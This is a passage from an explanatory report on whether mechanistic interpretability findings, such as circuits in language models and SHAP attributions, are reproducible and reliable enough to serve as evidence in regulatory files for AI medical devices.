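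Orgad and colleagues want researchers to apply the proposed action, test it in realistic conditions and show that it beats ordinary methods such as prompting and retraining without harming other abilities. They acknowledge that these ordinary methods often control language models better than interpretability methods do. None of the clinical experiments here fully meets this standard. CAST comes closest, but its advantage over simpler fixes is uncertain, and nobody has tested whether its explanations help clinicians.

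Basu's team concludes that regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. That is reasonable, but their experiment tested automatic edits to the model, while oversight under the AI Act relies on a person who can override the output. A clinician warned by a probe could reject a wrong recommendation without changing the model, but none of these studies tested this.

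Most of these methods also require access to a model's weights and activations. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's closed model may have neither, and could then use only prompting, repeated attempts and whatever retraining the supplier allows.

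## Whether mechanistic findings are reproducible enough for a regulatory file

A manufacturer could file a mechanistic finding as evidence about its device even if editing the model does not correct its errors. But a regulator could rely on it only if a second competent analyst studying the same model would reach a compatible conclusion. Researchers have tested this mainly for circuits in small language models doing simple word tasks. Analysts would often report different circuits for the same model, though different circuits do not always imply different explanations of how it works.

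### How analysts find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph, with components as points and the flow of information between them as connections. A developer looking for the circuit through which a pneumothorax model responds to chest drains has to make choices at each step.

| Step | What the developer has to choose |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the behaviour | Which X-rays to use, and whether to measure the pneumothorax score itself or its lead over the score for "normal" |
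| 2. Pick a contrasting input | The same X-ray with the drain digitally removed, another patient's X-ray, or the original with random noise added |
| 3. Measure each connection's effect | Whether to replace its normal activations with those from the contrasting input, an average or zero, and whether to measure the effect exactly or estimate it |
| 4. Combine the effects over many X-rays and keep the strongest connections | Whether to use the mean or the median, and where to set the threshold |
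| 5. Test the remaining subgraph | How to disable the rest of the network, and how closely the subgraph must match the full model |

Measuring the effect of each connection exactly requires separate runs for every connection and every input, so analysts usually estimate the effects from gradients. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared the two approaches in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was about half the mean when the effect was measured exactly, and often exceeded the mean when it was estimated.

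For the final test, Wu, Tonin and Cevher divide the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026). If adding a drain raises the full model's score from 0.3 to 0.8 and the circuit's score from 0.3 to 0.7, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, where 1 would be ideal.

This score also depends on which connections the analyst keeps during the test. Some analysts keep only the connections they selected, while others keep every connection leading out of the selected components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the second approach could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

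### One model analysed in thousands of ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices would affect a regulatory file. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, and a single task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name.

Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

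- the quantity used to score connections (seven options)
- the way of replacing activations (seven)
- the type of contrasting prompt (four, where relevant)
- the metric for judging the circuit (four)
- the threshold (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

One of the scoring options crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

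A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a manufacturer might put in its technical file under the AI Act. Each statement specified whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale calculated how often two analyses led to different statements.

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
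|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same way of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| All analyses, with circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes treating a finding as fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of analyses, depending on the regulator's tolerance. None of the versions tested reached 80%. The program also wrote statements for people affected by a decision. These began with the part of the prompt the circuit drew on. Even the simplest of these statements, which took only two values, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

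Standardising one choice would not solve the problem. The choice of metric affected the statements most, but the way of replacing activations, together with the type of contrasting prompt, had the largest effect on circuit size. A standards body that looked only at the circuits could therefore standardise the wrong choice.

When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the statements based on them differed in 27.5% of pairs, against 42.3% for random sets of connections. The paper therefore does not conclude that circuits are meaningless. It also draws no conclusions about larger models or other tasks. Mahale planned a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

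The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, and a reviewer could have rejected the least accurate ones at once. But the statements also differed in 57% of pairs among circuits with 2,000 connections, so small circuits don't explain all the disagreement. Of the 3,107 analyses that produced the most common statement, 2,692 had circuits with at least 5,000 connections. Random sets of connections that large touch every component and always produce the same statement, so agreement at that size is weak evidence about the model.

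Mahale also invented the statements, and a regulator has little reason to care which layers respond to a chest drain. Analysts who disagreed about the layers might still agree that the model relies on drains, but nobody has run a similar experiment on a medical model to find out.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Two analysts can explain the same network differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a small network should raise an alert when exactly one of two radiologists reports a collapsed lung. It could check that at least one reported it but not both, or it could check whether only the first or only the second did.

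| A reports it | B reports it | At least one | Both | First route: at least one, but not both | Only A | Only B | Second route: only A or only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No alert | No | No | No alert |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Alert | Yes | No | Alert |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Alert | No | Yes | Alert |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No alert | No | No | No alert |

If the network contains both routes, two analysts could each isolate a different one, and both circuits would pass an accuracy test. The difference matters if a developer wants to edit the network. Disabling the component that detects "both" would make the first route raise false alerts whenever the radiologists agreed on a collapsed lung, but would not affect the second route.

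In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the logical function XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both. Larger networks generally had more valid explanations, while training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

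A large medical model could behave differently from such a tiny network. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

An explanation may not have to be unique. It might be enough that it predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it. This is a sensible standard for a device regulator, who could accept two different circuits as explanations of the same model if both correctly predicted that it would miss untreated patients. If the circuits predicted different failures, the manufacturer would have to test which prediction was right.

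### When different circuits do the same work

Differences between circuits are not necessarily disagreements. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words. Yet the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, and connections that seemed specific to one kind of word also worked for the other.

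Mahale tested whether this could explain the conflicting statements. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60.3% of the time, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable in that experiment, though the test was harsh because it included inaccurate circuits.

Some disagreement comes from using too little data. In a 2025 study of GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits, defined as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80).

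Better methods can reduce this variation. When Wu and colleagues resampled the data, their method of scoring connections was at least as stable as a leading method. But they found that differently worded prompts could activate different circuits. For one grammar task in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap. This would be a serious problem for a model that reads clinical notes, because doctors can describe the same symptom in many ways.

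Circuits are not the only mechanistic findings that vary, as Duan's retrained ECG autoencoders showed.

### Attribution methods and performance tests

Attribution methods also give inconsistent results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same case, changing only the sample of other cases that SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs. For one refused loan, the three main reasons were the amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, current account status and credit history in the second. They found such changes across several datasets, including one on diabetes, even for predictions made with high confidence.

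*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a milder result. Rerunning SHAP or LIME, a similar method, changed the size of the attributions, but converting a number such as age into categories barely changed the ranking of inputs.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods whose rankings had a median correlation below 0.5. The paper notes that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so analysts should first check that the methods address the same question. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on a model that sorts medical abstracts by disease type. The methods agreed more on clear-cut categories than on ambiguous ones,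 where an explanation would be most useful.

These results do not show whether attributions or circuits are more reproducible, because choosing the same three inputs out of eight is much easier than choosing the same 200 connections out of 32,491. SHAP has a practical advantage in that a manufacturer can reduce the variation between runs by using a larger sample, though this takes more computation. The manufacturer still has to choose which patients the sample should represent, just as a circuit analyst has to choose a contrasting input.

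Performance tests are easier to repeat than mechanistic analyses. If two analysts run an unchanged X-ray model on the same images with the same labels, they should get nearly the same AUC, and standard statistics can estimate how much it might vary with other patients. Analysts still make choices that affect the result, such as how many patients with chest drains to include, but a reviewer can understand and check those choices without studying the network. The results show how often the model fails in each patient group, but not how it produces its outputs.

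### A proposal for auditing mechanistic studies

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review process that continues after publication. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, which would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would alert people following the claims that depended on it. The community would turn lessons from these reviews into guidelines that professional auditors could use.

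In a hypothetical medical audit, researchers say they have found the components that a model uses to recognise possible heart attacks in short patient descriptions. The auditors define the behaviour, obtain the exact model and code, inspect the prompts and check that the contrasting prompts change the model's answer. They then reproduce the main results on new prompts. They find a problem only when they examine the metric.

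The researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". If patching a component raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% to 30%, while unrelated words become less likely, the component appears to favour "urgent" even though the two answers remain equally likely. When the auditors compare the two answers directly, they find that several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. They reject the study for clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a suitable metric.

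Reproducing the original analysis would not have exposed this error, because the second team would have used the same metric. The audit caught it because someone questioned the choice of metric. Mahale's results suggest that auditors should question the other analysis choices too, since 59.4% of pairs of analyses that used the same metric still gave different statements.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by proposing minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. They warn against treating a passed checklist as proof that a study is correct. Their platform is still a proposal and has no users. They acknowledge that regulators would also need to decide who writes the guidelines and how to enforce them.

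### What a medical device file would need

The file for the pneumothorax model should state what the analysis was meant to find out, such as whether the model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax in emergency patients. A circuit for some other behaviour would not help a device regulator, even if the study was audited and the circuit was reproducible.

The manufacturer should also set acceptance criteria before seeing the results. It might require that two independent teams, each using its own reasonable settings, reach the same conclusion about drains, and that this conclusion predict the model's errors on new X-rays. The second requirement matters because both teams could make the same mistake. Mahale's proposed rule measures only agreement, and manufacturers could pass it more easily by listing few alternative settings or writing a vague statement.

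Regulators have little to draw on when judging such criteria. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether a mechanistic interpretation is complete or will generalise. According to Orgad and colleagues, verifying claims that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

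The file would also need error rates for the method. Lan and colleagues recommend testing methods on models whose circuits are already known, and mention a collection of 86 such models. A manufacturer could do something similar by training some X-ray models to rely on drains and others not to, then asking analysts to tell them apart. Suppose the analysts detected 90% of the models with the shortcut and cleared 80% of those without it. If ten of every 100 products on the market had the shortcut, the analysts would find nine of them but wrongly flag 18 others. Only a third of their positive findings would be right, so each would need confirmation by another test.

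The manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis after each model update. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, warn that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when developers only add more training data from similar sources. A circuit found in the previous version might no longer exist in the new one, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

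### Access to the model

A company that trained its own X-ray classifier can do all of this work, but Michaelov and colleagues conclude that mechanistic research on closed commercial language models is impossible.

Closed models make ordinary tests less reliable too. A supplier may change a model unannounced or withdraw the version a manufacturer tested. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Hidden instructions and filters around a model can also affect its answers, so a tester cannot tell whether the model itself caused an error. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends recording the supplier's version label and the exact dates of use, and keeping copies of inputs and outputs where possible. Those records would help an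 investigator establish what a product did, but not how the model produced its output.

Under European device law, the manufacturer rather than the supplier must deal with this problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that large language models' general abilities conflict with the MDR's approach to risk management, in which the manufacturer defines, estimates and reduces the risks of a product with a specific medical purpose.

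Open weights remove the main obstacle to reproducing mechanistic findings, but some gaps remain. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the developers of the major open-weight models used in earlier medical work, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, had not disclosed their pretraining data. An analyst could find a false association in such a model but be unable to trace it to its source. The paper presents medical versions of three models that have open training data as well as open weights.

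A supplier that wants to keep its weights secret could analyse the model in-house and give the manufacturer a report. But the regulator would have to trust one analyst's choices unless the supplier let an independent team repeat the work on the same version of the model.
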